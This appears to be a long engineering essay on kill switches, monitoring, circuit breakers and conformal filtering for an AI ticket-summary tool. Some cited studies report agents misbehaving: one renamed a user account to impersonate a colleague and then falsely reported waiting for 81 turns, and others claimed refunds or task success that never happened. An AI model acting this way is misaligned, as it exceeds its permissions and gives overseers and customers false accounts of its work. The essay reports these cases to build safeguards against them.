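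In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein still argues for kill switches, because engineers need ways to change a running system when it behaves unexpectedly. He cautions that every such control makes the system more complex and so adds new ways for it to fail.

### The red button that took 40 minutes

Google Cloud's failure on 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorized and within quota. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, traces the fault to a feature added on 29 May. The fault did not appear during the region-by-region release because the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy data arrived.

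That data arrived two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time. It contained unintended blank fields, and Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

The feature had a "red button", a control for turning off that part of the code. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The button was ready at about minute 25 and fully rolled out by minute 40. In *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, Congdon (2025) considers the diagnosis fast, but notes that a worldwide failure was bound to get attention quickly. A tool that posts plausible but false summaries would probably take longer to diagnose. Even with an equally quick diagnosis, the support tool would make 180 seriously wrong posts in the 30 minutes it took to finish the rollout.

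Pressing the red button didn't end the outage. In the larger regions, many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all read from. Service Control lacked the usual protection, randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random time before trying again and the range of possible waits grows after each failure, perhaps up to one second, then two, then four. Engineers had to limit how fast the copies restarted and send some of the load to other databases. Recovery in us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. According to Google's preliminary report, in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), the last of the other regions recovered at 12:48, more than an hour after the red button had reached them all.

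Google says a feature flag would have caught the bug before release, because engineers would have turned the feature on gradually, starting with internal projects. Hochstein asks how Google can know this, since the bug stayed hidden for two weeks in the live system (*Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, 2025). A flag helps only if someone also supplies the data that triggers the bug while the feature is on for few users.

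### Testing a switch before an emergency

A fault like Cloudflare's could easily go unnoticed in the support tool. Suppose an engineer turns off emails but leaves summaries on. The queue worker correctly skips the email. The next step tries to record the email's ID on the ticket and crashes because there isn't one, so the summary doesn't post either. A test that checks only whether emails stop would pass, so the team also has to check that everything else keeps working.

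Four switches, one each for generation, posts, fields and emails, have 16 on/off combinations. An automated test can try all of them before every release. It should include jobs at different stages, such as one waiting for the model, one in the queue, and one that has posted its summary but not yet sent its email. Google's failure is a reason to include blank and malformed data too. The team should test each fallback level in the same way, including the return to normal operation.

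Automated tests don't show how long people take. Google had a button, but about 15 minutes passed between finding the cause and having the button ready. A regular drill in the live system would reveal a delay like that. GitLab's yearly review of its permanent flags asks whether each is still needed, which doesn't establish that it works. For the support tool, a drill every few months might go like this:

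1. At a quiet hour, a colleague asks the engineer on duty to stop all writes for one small customer who has agreed to take part. The engineer uses only the runbook and ordinary permissions.
2. The colleague notes the time of the request, the time the engineer uses the switch and the time of the last write in the helpdesk's own log.
3. Both check that other customers still receive summaries.
4. They leave the writes off long enough for a backlog to form, then turn them back on and watch the load on the helpdesk.
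5. They repeat the drill with someone who hasn't done it before.

Turning the writes back on deserves as much attention as stopping them. Hochstein notes that a recovering system runs in a different mode from normal, which makes its behaviour hard to test. Suppose the support team holds all summaries for an hour, and 2,400 tickets build up. If the helpdesk can accept summaries for 60 tickets a minute, and 40 new tickets are still closing each minute, that leaves 20 a minute for the backlog, which will take two hours to clear. Workers that exceed the helpdesk's limit and retry immediately whenever it refuses a write could overload it, as Service Control overloaded its database. Testing with one customer's backlog won't reveal this, so the team should also test a full-sized backlog on a copy of the helpdesk.

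Whether to do a real stop in stages depends on how much harm the delay would cause. If the team is turning off a feature that nobody needs, it can start with one customer and wait an hour before continuing. If summaries are already going wrong, trying the switch on one customer for five minutes allows up to 30 more wrong posts. That delay may be justified if nobody has ever used the switch, but not if it worked in last month's drill. If the tool is emailing false promises of refunds, the team should stop all emails at once and accept the risk that the switch breaks something else.

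The switch also has to work when the system around it is down. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers lost their monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. Google has since promised to keep its monitoring and communication running when its main systems fail, and Cloudflare is improving its "break glass" controls, which are emergency routes for when the normal ones are down.

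The support team can look for such dependencies in a test environment by disabling the flag service, the login system, the chat tool and the queue's database one at a time, and trying to stop a write each time. Some attempts will probably fail, so the team needs a second way to stop writes, such as revoking the tool's key to the helpdesk. The instructions for revoking the key, and the phone number of the administrator who can do it, should also be stored outside the helpdesk.

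## Deciding when to stop

Even a well-tested switch does nothing until a person or program triggers it. In the support tool's exposure sum, most of the seriously wrong posts went out before anyone noticed a problem.

### Signals and their blind spots

A team can watch at least seven signals, and each misses something:

| Signal | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider errors and slow replies | Outages, overload, expired keys | Wrong text that arrives on time |
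| Malformed output | Replies that the tool can't parse, values not on the permitted list | A false root cause that is on the list |
| Missing sections | Empty or cut-off summaries | False statements in the sections that are there |
| Unsupported claims | A promise or date that appears nowhere in the ticket | Mistakes already in the ticket, important omissions |
| Human edits and deletions | Errors that staff notice and bother to fix | Errors in summaries that nobody reads |
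| Complaints | Harm that has reached someone | Errors that customers can't see or haven't noticed yet |
| Unusual write volume | Loops, duplicate posts, mass changes | Wrong text posted at the normal rate |

After the supplier's update, the technical signals and the write volume would look normal. A check for unsupported claims might catch the promises nobody made. Staff edits would probably rise slowly, because the tool posts summaries on newly closed tickets, which people have little reason to reopen.

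Counting writes can also miss an agent that does harm with very few. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. A rule against editing user accounts would have stopped it, but a limit on the number of writes wouldn't have.

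It can take weeks to trace complaints to a fault. In August 2025, a bug at Anthropic sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August made the bug worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), complaints spiked on 29 August, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's change. Anthropic's evaluations also missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. During the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, Anthropic again found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It says specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the faults. The support team could collect such examples with a "report this summary" button that attaches the provenance record, and count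 complaints by model version.

### Circuit breakers

Errors and delays are the easiest signals for a program to count. A circuit breaker counts them and stops calls automatically when the failure rate crosses a threshold. The name comes from electrical circuits, where current flows only while the circuit is closed. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states:

1. Closed: calls go through as normal, and the breaker counts recent failures. If there are too many within a set period, the breaker opens.
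2. Open: the breaker rejects every call immediately, without contacting the provider, and starts a timer.
3. Half-open: when the timer runs out, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they all succeed, it closes and resets its count. If any of them fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

The tool therefore doesn't wait for a provider that is down or flood it with calls as it recovers. Microsoft warns against using one breaker for several independent services. If the support tool counted helpdesk and email failures together, an email outage could also block summaries.

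The settings need to suit the feature's traffic. By default, one common breaker opens when 10% of calls fail, provided there were at least 100 calls in the last 30 seconds (Microsoft, 2025). The support tool makes only about 20 calls in 30 seconds, so this breaker would stay closed even if every call failed. A five-minute window would hold about 200 calls, enough to meet the minimum. tianpan.co's *The Disable Switch Is the Real Product* gives 20% over 60 seconds as a common threshold and suggests also tripping the breaker on slow replies, long queues and unexpected spending.

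More sensitive monitors catch faults sooner but cause more false alarms. Chen and colleagues describe a Microsoft monitor that reports a serious incident when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. Of the generative AI incidents that Microsoft's monitors reported, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for its other cloud services.

None of these settings helps when the text is fluent but wrong. In the hour after the supplier's update, the breaker would count 2,400 successful calls and no failures, although about 360 of the summaries were seriously wrong. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes the same problem in gateways that switch providers after an error, because they treat a valid response with worse content as a success.

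A team can set the breaker to count a failed content check as a failure, but the breaker will miss any errors the check misses. If the check catches half of the seriously wrong summaries, the measured failure rate after the update will be about 7.5%, which is still below a 10% threshold.

### Checking a sample of posts

A simple way to measure quality directly is to have a person read a random sample. Suppose someone checks 20 posts against their tickets, and the tool stops if two or more are seriously wrong. If *p* is the true error rate, the chance of stopping is one minus the chance of finding no errors or exactly one:

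P(stop) = 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ − 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹

At the normal error rate of 1%, this is 1 − 0.818 − 0.165 = 0.017, so the rule stops a healthy tool about 1.7% of the time. At 15% it is 1 − 0.039 − 0.137 = 0.824, so the rule catches the bad update about 82% of the time. Other sample sizes and thresholds give different results:

| Posts checked | Stop at | False stop (1% wrong) | Caught (5% wrong) | Caught (15% wrong) |
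|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.4% | 9% | 46% |
| 20 | 1 | 18% | 64% | 96% |
| 20 | 2 | 1.7% | 26% | 82% |
| 20 | 3 | 0.1% | 8% | 60% |
| 50 | 3 | 1.4% | 46% | 99% |

A rise to 5% is hard to detect with any of these rules unless the team accepts many false stops. The figures hold only if the reader recognises every serious error. A reader who overlooks a third of them would catch the bad update only 61% of the time.

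Larger samples take longer to read. At a minute per ticket, checking 20 posts takes 20 minutes, though the reader can stop at the second serious error. When a check catches the fault after the bad update, the reader reaches that second error after about 10 tickets on average. In those 10 minutes, the tool posts another 60 seriously wrong summaries. If the team checks once an hour, the fault will also have been running for half an hour on average before the check begins, which adds 180 more. If the first check misses the fault, the next hour adds another 360.

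Checking more often shortens the delay but causes more false stops. With hourly checks, the rule would stop a healthy tool about once every two and a half days. One person checking continuously would finish 72 samples a day, which would lead to more than one false stop a day. Raising the threshold to three would cut that to about one every two weeks, but each check would catch the bad update only 60% of the time.

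How often the team stops by mistake also depends on how it counts errors. If it looks at the latest 20 posts after every new check, instead of using separate batches of 20, two errors that would have fallen into neighbouring batches can trigger the rule together. A false stop would then occur about once every 675 posts checked, compared with about once every 1,190 with separate batches.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) reran a standard statistical test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate after every new observation, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative treats monitoring as a series of bets. For the support tool, the team starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each check that the error rate has risen to 15%. A seriously wrong summary multiplies the money by 15 (0.15 ÷ 0.01), and any other summary multiplies it by about 0.86 (0.85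 ÷ 0.99). At the normal 1% error rate, the bets break even on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however often the team checks. Two seriously wrong summaries among the first 17 would reach it. A long run of good summaries leaves almost nothing to bet with, so the team has to restart regularly, and each restart carries its own one-in-20 risk of a false alarm.

A random sample can also miss a fault that affects only some tickets. When Li simulated a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it, but one that pooled all topics never did. The support team could sample each large customer separately, and emails separately from summaries.

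### Using a model to check a model

A person can read about 60 tickets an hour, but a language model could read all 2,400. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether language models used as judges notice when an agent falsely claims to have finished a job. Advani used 9,876 recorded runs of simulated customer service, in which software had compared the final database with the correct result. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming success, for example by announcing a refund it had never made.

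The judges did poorly. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A team that could review 10% of runs would find 13% of the false successes with the best judge and 72% with a simple classifier that Advani trained on word patterns, although half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as proof of success. They were models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends checking the system's actual state. For example, if a summary says that the customer received a refund, ordinary code can look for the payment in the billing system.

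The judge can also change without warning, because it is usually another model on a provider's servers. If the change lowers its scores, the team may roll back a feature that is working properly. To detect this, Li has the judge regularly rescore some of a fixed set of old outputs that people have already scored. Changes to the feature can't alter these outputs, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs. The rescoring has to be frequent enough to detect a change in the judge before it causes a false alarm about the feature.

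Risk monitoring can also combine a few human labels with many from a model, as *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does. In one of its tests, the error risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, slightly earlier than the comparison method, which raised it at about step 530.

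### Evidence that agents overlook

An agent might notice a fault by itself, but like a circuit breaker, it is more likely to miss a plausible wrong value than an explicit error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) planted faults in tools used by agents built on six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked. Telling two of the models to check every result made no clear difference.

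In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues examined what happens after an error enters a run. They covered 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks involved answering questions by searching the web, reading files or writing code. Anthropic's language model Claude annotated the runs. A separate instance read each run in full and completed a 38-field form covering where the first damaging error occurred, what contradicted it and how the agents responded. Claude had to point to a place in the record for every step it named.

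In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. An agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). The agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response removed the false belief, bad plan or wrong data that the error had left behind. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agents would probably have repeated it.

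The researchers have not yet had people annotate the same runs for comparison. An earlier project had recorded which step a person considered decisive for 88 runs, and Claude placed the first error within one step of it in 59% of them. The sample also contains only failures. If agents had spotted and fully repaired an error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample, so the study can't show how often such repairs work in general. None of the runs changed a shared or outside system, as a write-back feature does.

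A text search, which didn't depend on Claude's judgement, found that the provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A monitor that counts final answers would have recorded those 25 runs as finished.

Ariel Parnes's objection to kill switches, reported by Cybernews, is that a brake "doesn't tell you when to press it". One reply, based on these results, is that the evidence needed to decide often exists already, and an independent check could use evidence that the agent ignored. By Claude's assessment, a separate judge with access to that evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, and checking beliefs against the real environment could have caught it in 43%. Nobody has rerun the agents with those checks, and Advani's results suggest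 that 74% is too high for a judge that only reads transcripts.

Checks written in ordinary code look more promising. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reports that such checks beat paid models in a comparison of six ways to make output more reliable. Voting and self-correction by models withheld doubtful records but didn't correct them. That is still useful for a kill switch, which only needs a signal to stop.

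### What may happen automatically

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists fallback, human review and suspending a feature among the possible responses to an alarm. Whether a program should act alone depends on how much harm a false alarm would do and how easily the team could reverse the action.

Stopping writes is a good candidate for automation. A false alarm that takes someone 15 minutes to clear delays 600 summaries, but if nobody acts on a real alarm for 15 minutes, the tool posts another 90 seriously wrong ones. Mistakes in emails are harder to repair, so the team might stop sending them after a single serious error and accept more false alarms.

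How to decide when to resume depends on the fault. After a provider outage, a breaker can close by itself, because a successful trial call is good evidence that the provider is back. After a quality failure, trial calls succeed whether or not the text is true, so they don't show whether the fault is fixed. Polly, a programming library that includes circuit breakers, lets an operator hold a breaker open until someone closes it by hand. Before closing it, a person could read 20 new, unposted drafts from the tool and resume only if none is seriously wrong. If the error rate were still 15%, the tool would have about a 4% chance of passing this check, while a fully repaired tool would have an 82% chance.

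A person should also approve any mass deletion. If a program deleted the last hour's posts on a false alarm, it would remove about 2,376 summaries without serious errors along with 24 bad ones. Even after the real fault, 2,040 of the 2,400 summaries have no serious errors, and staff may have corrected some of the others. A program can safely list the suspect posts while someone decides what to do with them.

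## Producing a partial summary instead of failing or guessing

Stopping every write makes sense when the support tool is posting false text, but it is a poor response to one unreadable phone transcript or one doubtful sentence in an otherwise sound summary. In those cases, the tool can produce partial output instead.

Sometimes the tool lacks material because a source is missing, a model call times out or a reply reaches its length limit. Ordinary code can detect these gaps reliably because a step has failed. At other times the tool has a complete draft but withholds claims that the ticket doesn't seem to support. That judgment is an estimate, so the tool may withhold a true claim or keep a false one.

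### Valid output with missing sections

A model that writes a whole document in one reply can leave parts out without causing an error. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. The developers gave the model a full log and asked for a full summary in JSON. Every reply was valid JSON, but none met the required schema, which listed the sections and fields each summary had to contain. Some sections were missing their fields and others held empty lists. A crew member reading such a summary would have seen no pending tasks, whether or not the previous shift had left any.

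To find out why, the developers put every output field in a spreadsheet and asked whether its value already existed in the log. For more than half of the fields it did, including event times, entry numbers and severity levels. The exercise took hours, not days. The developers turned the result into a registry, a file that marks each field as either one to copy or one that needs the model's judgement, and rebuilt the system in four passes:

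1. Ordinary code copies the known values and puts the events in time order.
2. The model answers narrow questions, such as which section an entry belongs in. Each answer carries the entry's ID.
3. Ordinary code merges the two. It builds each record from the original log entry and adds only the fields that need judgement. If the model also returns a severity level that differs from the log's, the code keeps the log's value and records the conflict.
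4. The model links each conclusion to the log entries behind it. This is the newest pass and the one the developers have tested least.

The new system met the schema on seven of 15 synthetic logs (47%). In all eight failures, the operator had logged no system conditions. Part of the code reported an absence only if it found at least one source record, so with no records it left the section empty. In other cases the model had returned an empty list of follow-up tasks. The developers changed the code to add an entry that lists what it examined and states that it found nothing. Compliance rose to 73% and then to 100%, and stayed there when they switched to another model.

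The percentages make the last step look more impressive than it is, because the schema check tests whether each section has content, and the final fixes added content that reports an absence. The check doesn't test whether the model classified an event correctly, and none of the logs came from a real shift. Still, the next crew can now distinguish an empty shift from a broken summary. In these entries, "the operator logged no conditions" is safer than "no conditions occurred", because an operator may have forgotten to log them.

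### Building a summary in pieces

The support tool could use the same division of work:

1. The tool reads each source separately and notes the result. On one ticket, it reads all 12 messages and all three work notes, but the request for a phone transcript times out.
2. Ordinary code copies the known facts, such as the customer's name, the product and the closing time.
3. The model writes each remaining section in a separate call with its own time limit. If one call fails, the tool keeps the other sections. Separate calls cost more, so a team might group sections that use the same sources.
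4. Ordinary code validates each section, which includes checking that the reply ended normally. Model providers usually return a reason for stopping along with the text, so the code can recognise a reply that reached its length limit.
5. The tool attaches a coverage record, machine-readable data that lists the inputs and sections the output covers and gives a reason for each gap.
6. The tool saves the result with the status "partial".

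For this ticket, the coverage record might look like this:

```json
{
  "status": "partial",
  "sources": {
    "messages": {"read": 12, "total": 12},
    "work_notes": {"read": 3, "total": 3},
    "call_transcript": {"read": 0, "total": 1, "reason": "timeout"}
  },
  "sections": {
    "problem": {"state": "complete"},
    "root_cause": {"state": "withheld", "reason": "low_support"},
    "promises": {"state": "incomplete", "reason": "no_call_transcript"}
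  }
}
```

The section on promises is incomplete even though the model returned text for it, because staff may have made promises by phone. To catch this, the registry has to list the sources each section depends on.

The tool should build the coverage record from the results of each step. It shouldn't ask a model what is missing, because models have been poor at this. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked for the missing lines. The best model scored 71.2 out of 100. Three of the models also had to find inserted lines, and they scored at least 86. Newer models probably do better with two versions side by side, but a tool that checks a summary has no complete version to compare it with.

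Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether models can detect missing facts in AI-written medical notes. They removed one known fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. Models acting as judges then scored each flawed note and its original version against the transcript of the consultation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the question and taking votes didn't produce a usable detector of omissions.

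The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive version still caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. The other version, which named the missing fact, caught 24.6%, with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. A coverage record can show that the phone transcript is missing, but not that the model read all 12 messages and ignored the one that mattered.

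### Making other programs respect the gaps

People need to see each gap marked in the summary itself, for example "Promises to the customer: incomplete, because the phone transcript was unavailable". Marking gaps also helps any model that reads the ticket later. When Fu and colleagues put a placeholder wherever they had removed a line, models' scores rose by 35.7% on average.

A "partial" label isn't enough for other programs that read the summary, because those written before the tool had that status won't check for it. A monthly report on root causes, for example, might count a blank as "no fault found". The team can save partial summaries in a separate field, so that older programs find no summary at all until the team updates each one to accept them. A program that issues refunds or emails customers should act only if every section it uses is complete.

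The tool also mustn't erase existing data when it leaves a gap. If a staff member has already entered a root cause and the tool withholds its own, it should leave the field unchanged.

A transcript that timed out may be available an hour later, so some partial summaries can be completed without a person's help. If 5% of summaries are partial, the tool produces 120 partial summaries an hour, twice as many as one person can read. The tool should therefore retry automatically, fill in only the missing sections and stop after a fixed period, perhaps a day. It can then change the stated reason for the gap from "timeout" to "unavailable", so that nobody keeps waiting for the transcript.

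### Withholding claims that lack support

A summary can have every section and still contain an invented promise. Conformal filtering is a statistical way to decide which claims to remove. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced it for text from language models. It has four steps:

1. A model splits the text into separate claims.
2. A scoring program estimates how likely each claim is to be correct.
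3. The team sets a threshold using examples that people have checked.
4. The tool keeps the claims that score above the threshold.

Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim by having the model write five more answers to the same question and counting how many contained the claim. A tool that has the source text can instead use an entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports another. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small entailment models matched or beat large language models at this, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

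To set the threshold, someone reads *n* past summaries and marks every claim as supported or unsupported. For each summary, the team notes the highest score that any unsupported claim received, or the lowest possible score if there were none. A threshold at that value would have removed every unsupported claim from that summary. The team then chooses α, the share of filtered summaries that may still contain an unsupported claim. It sorts the *n* values from lowest to highest and uses the *k*th as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up:

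*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The method then guarantees:

P(every claim kept is supported) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that the new summary comes from the same mix as the checked ones, so that all *n* + 1 summaries could have come in any order with equal probability. Statisticians call this exchangeability. The new summary's value is then equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 values, so the chance that it is no higher than the *k*th checked value is at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

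Suppose the support team checks 99 summaries and accepts α = 0.1. Then *k* = 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the 90th value happens to be 0.62. The next ticket is from a customer who saw two charges in March. A member of staff approved a refund, but the finance team cancelled it because the second charge was for the customer's other account. The model's summary contains seven claims:

| Claim | True? | Score | Kept at 90% (above 0.62) | Kept at 95% (above 0.93) |
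|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer reported two charges in March | Yes | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| Support approved a refund on 4 March | Yes | 0.91 | Yes | No |
| The customer pays by card | Yes | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| The customer has two accounts | Yes | 0.71 | Yes | No |
| Finance cancelled the refund on 6 March | Yes | 0.58 | No | No |
| A billing error caused the second charge | No | 0.55 | No | No |
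| Support offered a free month | No | 0.44 | No | No |

At 90%, the filter removes both false claims. It also removes a true one, because the work note about the cancellation said only "reversed, see finance" and the scoring program gave the claim too low a score. At 95%, *k* is 95 and the threshold rises to 0.93. Only one claim remains, and staff could probably read it in the ticket's subject line.

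The kept claims may not read smoothly, but having a model rewrite them brings back the risk of fabricated claims, according to *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026). A plain list of the claims is safer for a ticket.

### What strict settings cost

In the original tests, Mohri and Hashimoto checked 50 answers from GPT-4 for each of three datasets. Filtering raised the share of fully correct biographies from under a third to about 80%, and it kept around half of the claims. Results at stricter settings have been less encouraging. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filtered answers from two older models that searched for documents in up to three rounds. The results for GPT-4o-mini on two sets of questions show how much the cost varies:

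| Question set | Target | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 70.3% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 32.0% | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 92.6% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 78.0% | 60.3% | 89.5% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

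The Natural Questions answers met the 95% target even though more than 90% of them were empty, because an empty answer contains no unsupported claims and so counts as a success. The non-empty answers were hardly more reliable at the strictest setting than at the loosest. On TriviaQA, the stricter setting did make the remaining answers more reliable, but about half of the answers were lost.

Part of the loss at 95% probably comes from the small samples. Each set had 60 questions, and the researchers used 30 of them to choose the threshold. At a 95% target, *k* = ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the highest of the 30 values set the threshold. A 90% target needs at least nine checked examples and a 95% target at least 19. With only that many, one unusual ticket could set a threshold so strict that it removes everything from most summaries.

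Chen and colleagues' March 2026 tests also produced many empty or uninformative outputs at strict settings. The researchers recommend measuring how often any content remains and whether it is enough to answer the question. The method assumes that new cases resemble the checked ones, so they also tested it on cases that do not. In one test, they set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from another model, Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct outputs fell below the target in several cases, most clearly on mathematics problems.

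In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further the results fell below the target. Adding enough false claims to the checked examples as well could restore the guarantee, but many more outputs then came out empty.

The supplier's update in the invented example is a change of this kind. The support team chose 0.62 by checking the old model's summaries, so the 90% guarantee no longer holds once the new model takes over. To restore it, someone has to check summaries from the new model. At a minute each, checking 99 of them would take more than an hour and a half, and marking every claim would probably take longer. Filtering is therefore a worse first response to a bad model update than switching to draft only.

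The guarantee also holds only on average across all summaries. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) set one threshold for texts about both inventions and landmarks. The average met the target, but the texts about inventions exceeded it and those about landmarks fell short. A support team could find a similar difference between delivery and billing tickets. The researchers then adjusted the threshold to each prompt and generated 300 texts per category to test this method. A small team could instead set separate thresholds for its two or three most common ticket types.

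### True sentences that mislead

In the refund example, the four claims that survive at 90% are all true, but a staff member who reads them will probably tell the customer that the refund is on its way. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, a 2026 position paper, uses "misleading" for content that is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. Its example is a sentence about a man who had a fight with his partner and decided to break up with her. Readers assume that the fight came first and helped cause the break-up, so the sentence misleads them if he had decided before the fight.

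Checking claims one at a time can't catch a summary that arranges accurate facts misleadingly. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged the events in accurate story summaries to suggest a different chain of causes. A standard checker that checks each fact separately scored 50.45 out of 100 at telling the accurate versions from the rearranged ones, where guessing scores 50. The best checker of any kind they tested scored 64.23.

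Losing facts can have a similar effect. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of AI agents different facts about an ethical dilemma or a news story and had them discuss it for three rounds. The facts that remained supported a misleading account in 64.5% of the ethical cases and 58.4% of the news cases. These rates may not apply to a support tool, because the facts were lost through discussion rather than filtering and a model judged the accounts. But the remaining facts were more general than the lost ones, and a filter could also favor general facts if specific claims are harder to confirm.

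One partial remedy is to keep a claim only if every claim it depends on is also kept. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to mathematical solutions, where removing step two can leave step three without any basis. To do so, the method maps which claims depend on which. It reached 90% factuality on this stricter standard and kept at least 80% of the claims.

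That wouldn't fix the refund summary. The cancellation depends on the approval, but the approval makes sense alone, so the method could still keep the approval and drop the cancellation. Ordinary code offers a simpler solution. The billing system stores the refund's current status, so the tool can copy "refund: cancelled" from there instead of having the model write it. Code can also sort events by their recorded times, which prevents the model from rearranging them. Neither step helps with facts that exist only in free text, such as a promise in a message.

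### Guaranteeing that important content stays

For free text, a team can reverse the aim of conformal filtering and limit how much important content disappears. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, do this by selecting whole sentences from the source. A model scores each sentence for importance, and the summary consists of the sentences at or above a threshold, word for word. The team chooses β, the share of important sentences that a summary must keep, and α, the share of summaries that may fail to do so:

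P(important sentences kept ÷ all important sentences ≥ β) ≥ 1 − α

To set the threshold, the team has people mark the important sentences in *n* past documents. For each document, the team finds the highest threshold that would still keep the required share of those sentences. It then uses the *k*th lowest of these values as the threshold, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down. With 100 documents and α = 0.2, that is the 20th lowest. Kuwahara and colleagues used 100 documents throughout and found that 50 could give comparable results.

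One of their datasets contains Chinese customer service conversations that average 25.5 sentences, of which 27% are important. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, the best scoring model allowed the method to remove 49% of the sentences. That leaves about 13 sentences, which is more of an abridged ticket than a summary. Every sentence comes from the conversation, so the result can't contain an invented promise, but it can repeat a customer's mistake.

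Asking a model directly to keep the important content worked less well. On transcripts of company earnings calls, this kept the required share of that content in only 55% to 70% of summaries, against a target of 80%. Having a model shorten the selected sentences worked much better than asking directly and produced text about as short. But it did worse than leaving the sentences unedited, and the guarantee doesn't cover rewritten text.

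With these settings, a summary could still omit the refund's cancellation. One summary in five may fail, and a successful one may still omit a fifth of the important sentences. Setting β to 1 requires a successful summary to keep every important sentence, but makes the text longer. The guarantee depends on what people marked as important and assumes that new tickets resemble the marked ones. It covers only the text the tool has read, so the coverage record still has to list the missing phone transcript.

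### Choosing between partial output, the source and nothing

A team can write its choice into code as a short list of rules, which the tool applies in order:

1. **If the text would go to a customer or trigger an action, and anything it needs is missing, send nothing.** A customer can't open the ticket to check what an email left out. The tool can pass the ticket to a member of staff instead.
2. **If the tool can't confirm that a source belongs to this ticket, post nothing from it.** A partial summary of another customer's complaint is worse than a blank. The same applies to a source that some readers of the ticket have no permission to see.
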